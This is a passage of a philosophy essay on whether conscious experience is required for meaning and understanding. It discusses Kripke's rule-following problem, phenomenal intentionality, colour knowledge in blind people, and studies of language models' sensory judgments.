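The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives more detailed reasons for a biological view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. Brains have no such division, because a neuron's activity changes the neuron itself and depends on chemistry and energy supply as well as electrical signals. Seth also thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body. He therefore considers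 it a serious possibility, though not a proven one, that experience depends on how living things keep themselves alive.

Seth's view makes it less clear what a replacement chip has to do. If it must reproduce a neuron's metabolism as well as its signals, it may have to be something close to a living cell, and we can learn little about computers from the argument. If it only has to reproduce the signals, Chalmers needs a reason to think that nothing else affects experience. His reason is that otherwise a person's experience could fade while they went on sincerely describing it as vivid. Seth would have to accept that this could happen, or explain why no chip could preserve the signals without the biology.

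### A theory that counts the wiring

According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, the experience a physical system has depends on how its parts affect one another. If two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position, cutting the connection in either direction changes how the pair behaves, so the pair works as a whole to some degree. If B copies A but has no effect on it, separating them in that direction changes nothing. The pair then has zero integrated information and, under the theory, no experience of its own.

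Integrated information theorists also apply the theory to meaning. In *Intrinsic Meaning, Perception, and Matching* (2024), William Mayner, Bjørn Erik Juel and Tononi hold that how an experience feels is also what it means to the subject. A cow in a dream can therefore mean the same to the farmer as one in her field, if the experiences are alike. This is a strong form of the meaning claim, but the theory identifies an experience with a causal structure that scientists could in principle work out, rather than relying on introspection to say what the experience is.

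On this theory, machines could understand, but never merely because of the program they run. When an ordinary digital computer simulates the two switches, their positions are numbers in its memory. The numbers don't act on each other directly, because a processor fetches them, calculates the new ones and stores those. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, applied the theory to a small computer simulating another system. The computer reproduced what the system did but not its causal structure. They conclude that a computer could simulate all our behaviour, perhaps even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences. Chips connected like neurons might preserve your experience, according to the theory, but Chalmers's single demon would not.

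A drawback is that experience could vanish without affecting anything a person says or concludes about it. The theory also implies that some unlikely things have experiences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. For someone who doesn't already believe the theory, this is a reason to doubt its conclusion about computers as well.

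### A workspace in a language model

Functionalists look for consciousness in the way a system handles information. According to *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, the brain contains many specialised processes that work mostly unconsciously. We become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes. If a cow steps onto the road ahead of you, visual processes may detect it first. Once the information reaches the workspace, you can warn your passenger, decide which side to pass on and remember the cow later.

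In 2025, a collaboration that included supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory published a test of both theories on 256 people. The results conflicted with some predictions of each theory, so neither has enough support for us to use it to decide whether a machine has experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model in July 2026. The finding bears on access consciousness, because a workspace makes information available, but it does not bear directly on qualia. To infer that the model feels anything, one needs the further premise that having information in a workspace is enough for experience. Many functionalists accept something like this premise. Integrated information theorists reject it, and would expect an ordinary computer running the same workspace to have no experience.

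## Whether an experience can settle which rule is meant

Even if a language model with a workspace did have experiences, it would still be unclear whether they gave its words one meaning rather than another. The same question arises for people, and it is especially hard for rules, because a rule applies to cases that nobody has considered yet. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Several supporters of phenomenal intentionality think that only experience can solve Kripke's problem, though Kripke himself thought that experience was no help.

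### Plus and quus

Suppose you have done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because you have always used "plus" for a different function, *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All your earlier answers fit both quus and addition.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum whatever anybody thinks, but it is the right answer to the question only if "+" means addition. The sceptic also allows that you may remember everything you have ever done, thought and felt, and he asks which of these facts made it true that you meant addition. If none did, nothing makes it true that you mean addition today. Kripke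 called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", but he argued that the usual replies fail.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke requires a good reply to pick out addition from all the functions that agree with your past answers, and to show why you *should* say 125, not just why you will. The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if you mean horse by "horse", it would be correct to apply the word to horses on Alpha Centauri and incorrect to apply it to cows there, although you will never meet either.

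The system of Ks and Ms also had two readings, but the same letter was always left at the end under both. Plus and quus give different results for 68 + 57, so no answer is correct under both.

W. V. Quine had raised a related problem in 1960. Whenever a rabbit is in front of you, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet still joined to the rest. A speaker of an unknown language who says a word as a rabbit runs past might be talking about the rabbit or about its parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. Asking "how many?" doesn't settle it either, because a translator could adjust the words for counting to fit either reading. Unlike quus, the rabbit-parts reading will never conflict with what the speaker says about any future rabbit.

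### Rules for applying rules

You might reply that you learned to add by a method, not from a list of sums. To add two numbers, you count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count them all. For 68 and 57, this gives 125.

But the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless somebody made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the quount is 5. You could give a rule for "count", but the sceptic could reinterpret the words in the rule too. A mental picture is also open to reinterpretation. An image of a green square might stand for green things, square things, or things that are green until 2100 and blue afterwards.

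Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, used a similar regress in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) against the view that intelligent behaviour consists in following rules. Before you can apply a rule, you have to recognise that your situation is one it covers. If that takes another rule, you will need a third rule to apply the second. Dreyfus thought that people stop the regress through practice, by eventually responding to familiar situations as they have learned to. He accepted that a computer also stops, because its basic operations need no interpretation, but he objected that it carries them out regardless of what the situation demands.

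The regress is a good argument against the idea that following a rule always means consulting one. It is a weaker argument against machines, since a pocket calculator's circuits respond to the keys without consulting anything. Both ways of ending the regress leave open Kripke's question of which rule is meant. If you add 1 to 99,999,999 on an eight-digit calculator, it shows an error. It might be adding and have run out of digits, or it might be correctly calculating a function that has no value there. We say it is adding because its designers wanted it to add. Your own training was also finite and fits more than one rule, but you have no designer whose intentions could settle which one you mean.

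### The argument that only experience is left

Many physicalists answer the sceptic by citing your *dispositions*. They say you meant addition because, if somebody had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have said 125. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. But the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, and you have no disposition to give sums for those.

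Simon Blackburn replies that dispositions can extend beyond what ever happens. An ordinary glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, but you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. We can learn little about you from what someone with such a brain would say.

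Mistakes cause another problem. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly calculating some other function.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) think that every physical account will fail in this way. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

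1. There are generally definite facts about what we mean and believe.
2. Physical facts, including facts about behaviour and function, do not fix them.
3. If physical facts do not fix them, only the felt character of thinking can.
4. So the felt character of thinking fixes what we mean and believe.

The third premise is about cognitive phenomenology, not sensations or images. Graham, Horgan and Tienson say that thinking "there's a rabbit" feels different from thinking "there's a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Pitt likewise holds that a thought has its content because of how it feels, not because of its relations to other things. Strawson asks how an experience could make a thought definite and answers, "It just can." He says that a god who knew your surroundings and could see what your thinking was like would know what you were thinking about. The god wouldn't need to know your surroundings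 if you were thinking about the number 2. Kriegel also argues from definite content to experience, though he explains experience differently.

Each premise is open to dispute. Someone could reject the first by saying that perceptual beliefs have definite contents but beliefs about arithmetic or electrons don't. Horgan and Graham think it is obvious that our thoughts have definite contents. Pautz replies by imagining a community that matches ours in its sensations, speech and behaviour but has no cognitive phenomenology. Its members would also say that their thoughts obviously had definite contents and, according to Horgan and Graham, they would be wrong. So the fact that this seems obvious to us is not strong evidence that it is true.

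The second premise is true only if every physical account fails, and some accounts do better than the simple appeal to dispositions. David Lewis argued that addition is a better candidate for what you mean than quus because it is more natural. Quus does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and functions of numbers. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every physical account fails.

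The third premise leaves out at least two possibilities. One is that nothing else explains why a thought is about addition, because this is a basic fact. The other is Pautz's own view that sensory experience is the source of all definite content. On his view, what you see and hear, together with what you are disposed to do, settles what you mean. This keeps a version of the meaning claim without requiring a special feeling of thinking about addition.

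The argument also needs better examples. The two thoughts about the rabbit use different words, which might account for any difference in how they feel. A fairer comparison would be between two people who both think "two plus two is four" in just those words, one meaning addition and the other quus. It is hard even to say how their experiences would differ. In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality but calls such claims about definite content "largely programmatic" so far. He tries to improve on them with examples from perception, including the principles by which we group what we see. For instance, an evenly spaced grid of dots can look like rows or columns. The grid really does look different in each case, but there is no obvious counterpart for sums too large to do.

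### Understanding as something that comes before the mind

Wittgenstein criticised an old and natural view of the mind. On this view, as Feyerabend summarises it in *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, the presence of a mental picture gives a word its meaning and forces us to use the word correctly. Understanding is then a mental process, like having a headache.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another person watches. The watcher suddenly says, "Now I can go on." He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just had a feeling that it was easy. He might even have continued with 41 without anything special coming to mind. Wittgenstein concludes that none of these experiences is the understanding, because people can understand the series without any particular one of them. A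 person can also have one of these experiences without understanding the series, as when he thinks of the formula but doesn't know how to use it.

This is strong evidence that understanding is not the same as any of the experiences on the list. A supporter of cognitive phenomenology can reply that the list leaves out the experience that matters, the experience of understanding the rule itself.

Kripke considers a reply of this kind, on which meaning addition is an experience with its own quale, known directly by introspection. He compares it to a peculiar headache that you get whenever you think of the plus sign. You couldn't work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5. If you decided that it meant "say 125", you would be interpreting it, and the sceptic could interpret it differently. The rule also has to determine the answers to infinitely many sums, which a momentary feeling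 doesn't do.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that Kripke's comparison with a headache is unfair. A headache isn't about anything, but on their view the feel of a thought, like the feel of seeing a red cube, is about something without being interpreted. This reply answers the headache argument, because if experiences can have content of their own, Kripke can't assume that the experience of meaning addition has none until it is interpreted.

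Kripke's worry about the infinitely many sums is harder to answer. He raises it again about the proposal that meaning addition is a basic mental state of its own kind, because he finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover every case when nobody has thought of each one. A defender can say that perception does something similar. If a plate looks round to you, your experience excludes triangles, stars and endless other shapes without listing them. But your experience doesn't distinguish a round plate from one with a million tiny straight edges. The sceptic can therefore ask why the experience of meaning addition should be any more precise, when the redefined quus differs from addition only for numbers far too large for you to add.

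### Feelings without the matching abilities

Pautz argues that even if thinking has its own feel, the feel of a thought could not determine its content by itself. He asks us to imagine a baby who, for a few seconds, has exactly the cognitive experience you have when you think that two plus two is four. Nothing else about the baby changes, so it still can't count and has no use for numbers. Pautz thinks it would be absurd to say that the baby believes that two plus two is four.

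In another of his cases, Elmer has the experiences that go with "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" swapped. When he says "there's a rabbit", he has the experience that supposedly makes his thought about rabbit parts. Yet he looks at the whole animal and insists that he means the whole animal, and all his sensations and behaviour are unchanged. If the experience alone determines the content of his thought, he is wrong about what he is thinking, and nothing he could say or do would show it.

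Siewert rejects cases like the baby's because he thinks cognitive experiences come in systems, so nobody could have one without many others. Pautz answers that his opponents consider these experiences distinct from all sensations and abilities. He adds that we normally expect distinct things to be separable, as sounds are from colours, so anyone who says these aren't should explain why.

Pautz suggests an explanation on his opponents' behalf. Some philosophers think that a physical property such as mass is more than a bundle of dispositions but couldn't exist without its usual effects. The experience of meaning addition might similarly be more than an ability to count but impossible without one. This view is consistent and would rule out both the baby and Elmer. But Pautz objects that nothing else would explain these necessary connections. They would also make counting and correcting mistakes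 part of what it takes to mean addition, so the feel alone would no longer account for it.

### The price of the second premise

Suppose that the feel of your thought fixes what you mean. If physical facts fixed the feel, they would also fix what you mean. So anyone who thinks that physical facts leave meaning open must then deny that they fix the feel, which is dualism about experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, phenomenal intentionality theory doesn't imply dualism by itself, but it does when combined with the claim that physical facts don't settle content. Graham, Horgan and Tienson recognise that their position may amount to dualism.

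Pautz considers two ways of connecting such feelings to the brain. Basic laws of nature might link a certain brain state to the feel of meaning plus rather than quus. Or the link might be absolutely necessary but impossible to explain, which avoids dualism only in name because it requires the same extra properties. Both options rely on a connection that has no explanation to explain why you mean addition.

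This means that a physicalist can't use the argument to support the meaning claim, though it doesn't make the argument invalid and won't worry someone who is a dualist for other reasons. Kriegel can avoid dualism because he is sympathetic to identifying the relevant experiences with functional properties, including ways of tracking the environment. Pautz points out that Kriegel then has only the same physical and functional facts as Fodor or Lewis. If these facts can determine that someone means addition, they can do so whether or not we add that some of them are felt.

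This choice also affects the exclusion claim. If physical and functional facts don't settle what we mean, they don't settle what a program's symbols mean either, and a program without experience would need some other source of definite meaning. If facts about use and function do settle what we mean, Kripke's problem gives no special reason to think they couldn't do the same for a program.

### Copying hieroglyphs

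In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) disputes a different link between experience and meaning. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean, though an Egyptologist could read the copy. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, so Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and purpose together are not enough to give symbols meaning for the person who produces them.

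He is right about that, and he says that the case doesn't show whether meaning *requires* consciousness. The reply to Kim's point about the man in the Chinese Room also applies here. The copier's experiences have nothing to do with what the inscription says, so Pitt and Strawson would not expect her to understand it. A counterexample to their view would need someone who had the experience of thinking what the inscription says without actually thinking it. Pautz tries to provide such a case with the baby.

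Krzanowski explains what the copier lacks by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. *Procedural* intentionality is aiming at a goal or following a procedure. *Semantic* intentionality belongs to states such as beliefs, which can be true or false for the system that has them. He thinks that to understand, a system must be committed to what it represents and able, in principle, to recognise its own mistakes.

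The copier has some of this. If she draws an owl facing the wrong way, she can compare it with the original, notice the mistake and correct it. She has beliefs about the shapes, which can be true or false for her, but she has no beliefs about what the shapes mean. So the example supports the narrow conclusion that experience and competence with the form of a symbol aren't enough for knowledge of its meaning.

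Krzanowski also argues that current language models don't understand, because their training rewards them for predicting text and gives them no commitment to truth. This argument doesn't depend on the copier. He allows that it is logically possible for a standard of correctness to emerge from a sufficiently complex functional organisation. If it did, his requirement might be met without any experience.

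### What makes an answer right

Smith's mistake is a good test for both sides, because an account of meaning has to explain what makes 28 wrong even though it seems right to him.

In Boghossian's modest version of the requirement, if "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether speakers therefore have a duty to use the word correctly. Either way, a theory of meaning has to distinguish correct uses from incorrect ones, even when the speaker gets the distinction wrong.

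Someone who explains meaning by function can't just say that Smith is malfunctioning, because this assumes that his function is to add. Jared Warren proposes looking only at what people do when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. But Smith may forget to carry even when sober. Henry Jackman argues that we should look at all of a person's dispositions together, which seems more promising. If Smith counts two heaps of 19 marbles, gets 38 and crosses out his 28, his wider behaviour fits addition better than it fits the function he seemed to be calculating.

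Nobody can make these corrections for numbers too large to check. For those numbers, a functionalist has to rely on something like Lewis's naturalness or accept that nothing settles what we mean. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about Smith that fixes the rule. We may say that Smith means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and we say it so that we know whom we can rely on when we buy five apples. This explains why we correct him. But a whole community can make the same mistake, so agreement with other people is not what makes 38 the right answer.

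Someone who explains meaning by experience can't appeal to Smith's sense that his answer is right, because 28 feels right to him. Wittgenstein observed that if whatever seems right to me is right, we can't talk about "right". She needs an experience whose content is addition and which makes 28 wrong however Smith feels about it. She must also show that the experience has this content by itself, and not because Smith can count marbles and would accept the correction. If whether he means addition depends on those abilities, the experience alone doesn't settle which rule he means.

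## What is grasped without the experience or without awareness

Pautz's baby had the feeling of thinking about addition but none of the abilities that normally go with it. People blind from birth are in roughly the opposite position with colours, which they talk and reason about but have never seen. Language models that learned only from text may have no experiences at all. Some experiments suggest that the brain can respond to the meaning of a word when the person is unaware of seeing or hearing it.

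These cases bear on several versions of the meaning claim. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that explanation could never enable a blind person to understand light and colour. On his version, people must have seen colours to know what a colour word means. On Bourget's version, people can have beliefs about a colour they have never seen, but they can't grasp those beliefs. The moderate and strong versions of phenomenal intentionality theory are about content in general. On the moderate version, a thought about red need not get its content from an experience of red. The strong version implies that unfelt brain processes represent nothing.

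### Colour words without colours

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank the 36 possible pairs of nine hues by similarity. Some participants had normal vision, some had one of three types of colour blindness, and some had never been able to see. The researchers converted the rankings into maps on which colours judged more similar lie closer together.

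When people with normal colour vision ranked the colour names, the map was Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. Colour-blind people's rankings of the names produced the same circle. But when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green, because they see little difference between those colours. They evidently knew that red and green are very different without being able to see it. A rod monochromat in the study, who sees only light and dark like the achromat in Bourget's example, ranked the names roughly as people with normal colour vision did.

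The totally blind participants did less well. Their rankings all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision, though they partly overlapped with those of colour-blind people. The rod monochromat had never experienced a hue either, which suggests that some of the difference came from other things that sight provides. But this is only one person, and someone who sees light and dark can at least notice that yellow things tend to be lighter than blue ones.

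Later research suggests that blind people know more than earlier studies indicated. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) states that blind adults know red and orange are similar to each other and different from blue and green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

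Blind people apparently don't need to match each colour with something they *have* experienced to manage this, as Locke's blind man did when he thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on how concepts depend on the senses, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar colour words were. The similarities showed up in part of the visual cortex in sighted people, but in areas involved in language in blind people. So two people can agree about colours while their brains do different things.

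### Sorting animals

Knowing how colours are related is different from knowing which things have them. Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people online. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that is higher when people use fewer words and agree about them.

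| Feature | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind participants agreed with sighted participants least about animals' colour. Sighted participants put white animals, including polar bears, sheep and swans, in one pile and pink animals (pigs and flamingos) in another. Blind participants did not group the animals this way. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should agree with sighted people most about colour, because it is much easier to tell someone that polar bears are white than to describe the shape of a sloth.

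Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. In their study, 55 per cent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, whereas 75 per cent of sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Between 30 and 50 per cent of blind participants thought that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, like most other land mammals. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the wolf and most blind people chose the gorilla. Inferring appearance from kind works fairly well for shape and texture but fails for colour, because animals of the same colour, such as polar bears and swans, can have little else in common.

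Locke had another explanation for the difference between shape and colour. Blind people know shapes by touch, so when they hear that a statue is round they can think of round things they have felt, but when they hear that a polar bear is white they can only connect one word with another. Kim and colleagues accept that their results don't fully rule out Locke's explanation.

The sorting task measures knowledge of animals, so it can't show how well anyone grasps a colour. A supporter of Bourget's version might cite the low figure for colour as evidence of poor grasp, but someone who doesn't know that flamingos are pink is missing a fact about flamingos. A sighted person who had never come across flamingos would be missing the same fact and could still know exactly what pink looks like.

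### Knowing why things have their colours

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested a different kind of knowledge. Their three experiments compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

In the first experiment, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But participants also judged whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour, and on this task the groups reasoned alike. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but thought two books were less likely to.

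The researchers invented the objects in the second experiment, so nobody could have learned about them beforehand. Participants imagined discovering an island whose people used green gems called "Enly" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" for spraying odourless chemicals around the home. They then guessed how likely the next object of each kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, which depended on whether the object was natural and whether its colour had a use.

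In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For natural objects, about a third of each group said that they just are that way, and a similar number mentioned a process such as photosynthesis. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed more over objects whose colour has no use, where 64 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other gave taste as the explanation.

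Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended this work to a question people seldom discuss, which is how many colours an object is likely to have. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults about 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups expected more colours on the fairy-tale book than on the manual, and more among the sweets than among the painkillers. Other people had rated how much a variety of colours would help each object serve its purpose. These ratings predicted the blind and sighted participants' estimates about equally well (correlations of 0.82 and 0.84).

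The two groups gave different reasons, though. Sighted people tended to mention books they owned, while a blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The average blind participant's estimates also matched those of a reference group of 40 sighted people somewhat less closely (a correlation of 0.59) than other sighted participants' estimates did (0.72).

These results are strong evidence against Locke's version. Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described their texture. Someone with that misunderstanding could hardly explain why a stop sign is red or predict the colour of the next gem on an imaginary island. The blind participants did both, so they understood colour in the sense of understanding why things have the colours they do.

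Bourget can keep his version by saying that a blind person grasps why a sign should stand out but not what the red looks like. His claim is then less striking, because a blind person who knows what red is similar to, what it is for and how it differs from a texture lacks little except the ability to recognise or imagine it, and nobody doubted that those abilities require sight. The studies do not affect the moderate and strong versions either, because every blind participant was conscious and had other senses.

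A supporter of conceptual role theories may see a difference in what blind and sighted people mean by colour words. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. If the content of a concept depends on its role in reasoning, a blind person's concept of *yellow* may differ slightly from a sighted person's. But this would be a difference in how they use the concept, which we can describe without mentioning experience.

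### What models can learn from text

Blind people may understand sight by analogy with hearing and touch, senses that a model trained only on text lacks. Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained exclusively on text. Its estimates were also higher for the number of colours on the fairy-tale book than on the manual. They had an average correlation of 0.5 with the estimates of each group, blind and sighted, so they matched people's estimates less closely than people's estimates matched each other.

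GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen". If it had learned only from text, it had never seen one. People who have seen manuals write this way, and the model had learned to write like them. So its reports of what it has seen are poor evidence that it has visual experiences, even when its answers are sensible.

Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to judge how similar two sensory stimuli are. They covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, and in every case the models' answers correlated significantly with people's. The answers about colour produced the colour circle, and those about pitch produced a spiral, which fits how notes sound to us. Notes get steadily higher as you go up a piano keyboard, but each C also sounds like the C below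 it, so the spiral places it directly above.

Marjieh and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on how much anyone could learn about perception from language, since a better learner might extract more. The results for colour need some caution, because the researchers specified colours by the codes that web designers use, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), a typical orange is (255, 128, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255), so red differs from orange by 128 in one number and from blue by 255 in two. A system could work out that red is closer to orange than to blue just by comparing the codes, without learning anything from how people talk about colours.

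Researchers have also asked models to rate how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models came closer to human ratings than smaller ones. But GPT-4o rated words higher than people did for hearing, touch and sensations from inside the body, and GPT-4 very often gave the maximum rating for vision.

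A larger comparison found a clearer gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. The comparison covered how words relate to one another as well as individual ratings, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University. For instance, pasta and roses might get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in how it looks and tastes. The models were most like people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less like them on sensory features, and least like them on features that involve moving the body.

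The same researchers found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which they classed as trained on both images and text, gave ratings closer to people's than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they classed as text-only. It is hard to tell whether the images made the difference, because GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer and more capable, and size alone seems to improve such ratings. Hauptman and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-4 as their example of a text-only model. Leading models are now usually trained on images too, which makes them less useful for finding out what can be learned from text alone. They may also use sensory knowledge differently from us. A model can give human-like ratings when asked for them but draw much less on sensory features than people do when it produces words freely.

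Even if images did close the gap, this wouldn't show that experience matters. A camera supplies contact with the world, which is all the robot reply requires. Someone who holds the meaning claim has to show that the camera helps by producing an experience, and comparing ratings can't show this.

The models' successes don't refute the meaning claim either, because Bourget and Masi never denied that a system without eyes can answer many questions about colours. The moderate version can also explain why the models' answers are good, since people who could see wrote most of their training text.

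### A colour space with the hues swapped

Some people will feel that a system with the whole structure of colour in it must know what colours are like. To see why this doesn't follow, consider a colour space with only four hues at the corners of a square. Going round the square they are red, yellow, green and blue. Any two neighbours are one step apart, and opposite corners are two steps apart. The six distances are:

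- **One step:** red–yellow, yellow–green, green–blue, blue–red.
- **Two steps:** red–green, yellow–blue.

If we swap red and green throughout the list of distances, the list stays the same, because both colors are one step from yellow and one step from blue. Someone who had only the distances couldn't tell whether we had made the swap.

Text contains more than distances. It also connects "red" with blood and "green" with grass, which shows which things each word applies to, but not how those things look. Suppose your experiences of red and green had been swapped since birth. You would still have learned to call blood "red", because everyone else did, and you would still have said that red is more like orange than like green. A model could learn from your writing without detecting the swap.

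A common objection is that colour space is lopsided. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so if your experiences of them were swapped, you would say that vivid blue things look pale, and people would notice. Perhaps no swap of human colours would be completely undetectable. Chalmers's argument about switching between neurons and chips is also meant to show that two systems with the same detailed organisation can't differ in their experiences. But a language model doesn't have the detailed organisation of a human brain, even when it gives the same answers about colours.

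The objection also concerns only *which* experience goes with each place in the space, not whether there is any experience at all. A spreadsheet can hold a lopsided list of distances as easily as a symmetrical one, and presumably it feels nothing. A functionalist may answer that, unlike a spreadsheet, a system that used the distances to tell things apart, remember them and choose between them would have colour experiences. She might be right, but her conclusion would rest on functionalism, not on the match between the model's colour circle and ours.

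### Words that nobody sees

The question about models is complicated because we don't know whether they have experiences. People do, so psychologists can study what a person takes in from a stimulus she is unaware of. In a typical experiment, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second before a jumble of letters or shapes covers it. Participants say they saw no word, then respond to a second, visible word. If a hidden "doctor" makes them quicker to recognise "nurse", they seem to have processed the meaning of "doctor". Anthony Marcel reported such effects in 1983, but critics objected that his participants might have glimpsed the hidden words.

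In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked participants to press one key for numbers above five and another for numbers below it. Participants responded faster when a hidden number shown just beforehand was on the same side of five as the visible one. They may have unconsciously compared the hidden number with five. But they had also pressed a key for the same few numbers many times, so they may simply have linked each shape with a key. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene tested this second explanation in 2001 with hidden numbers that participants had never had to respond to, and still found an effect.

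Other results suggest that the processing can be very crude. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald (2000) had participants repeatedly classify visible words such as "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant. Afterwards, a hidden "smile" worked like an unpleasant word, apparently because it starts like "smut" and ends like "bile". If participants had understood "smile", it would have pushed them towards "pleasant" instead.

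If some of these effects depend on meaning, as the experiment with new numbers suggests, they count against the strong version. Its supporters can reply, as they do about the process that guides your hand to a mug, that the brain only behaves *as if* it represented a number, or that the number produced an experience too brief to report. Such a brief experience is hard to rule out, because asking people what they saw tests only access consciousness.

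### Sentences and sums without awareness

Asael Sklar and colleagues claimed in *Reading and Doing Arithmetic Nonconsciously* (2012) that people can read and do arithmetic without awareness, which is much more than recognising a single familiar word or number. They showed rapidly changing coloured patterns to one of a participant's eyes and a still image to the other. The patterns dominate what people see, so the still image can stay invisible for a second or more, far longer than a masked word.

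When the hidden image was a phrase, participants became aware of odd phrases, such as "I ironed coffee", sooner than ordinary ones, such as "I ironed clothes". This would require the brain to combine the words before the person was aware of them. In other experiments, the hidden image was a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4". Participants then read a visible number aloud, and they were slightly quicker if it was the answer, in this case 2.

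Other researchers could not confirm these findings. Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel (2018) repeated the work on phrases and found no evidence that people combined the meanings of words they weren't aware of. That year, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data on sums and concluded that the evidence for unconscious arithmetic was weak.

Such studies may err in how they decide who was unaware. Researchers often test participants on the hidden images and keep only those who do no better than chance. David Shanks (2017) pointed out that this can include people who saw something but were unlucky in the test. Suppose a participant sees just enough to get 60 per cent of two-choice questions right on average. In a test of 20 questions, she has about a one in four chance of getting 10 or fewer right and being counted as unaware. With enough such participants, a small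 effect of partly conscious reading will look like an effect of unconscious reading.

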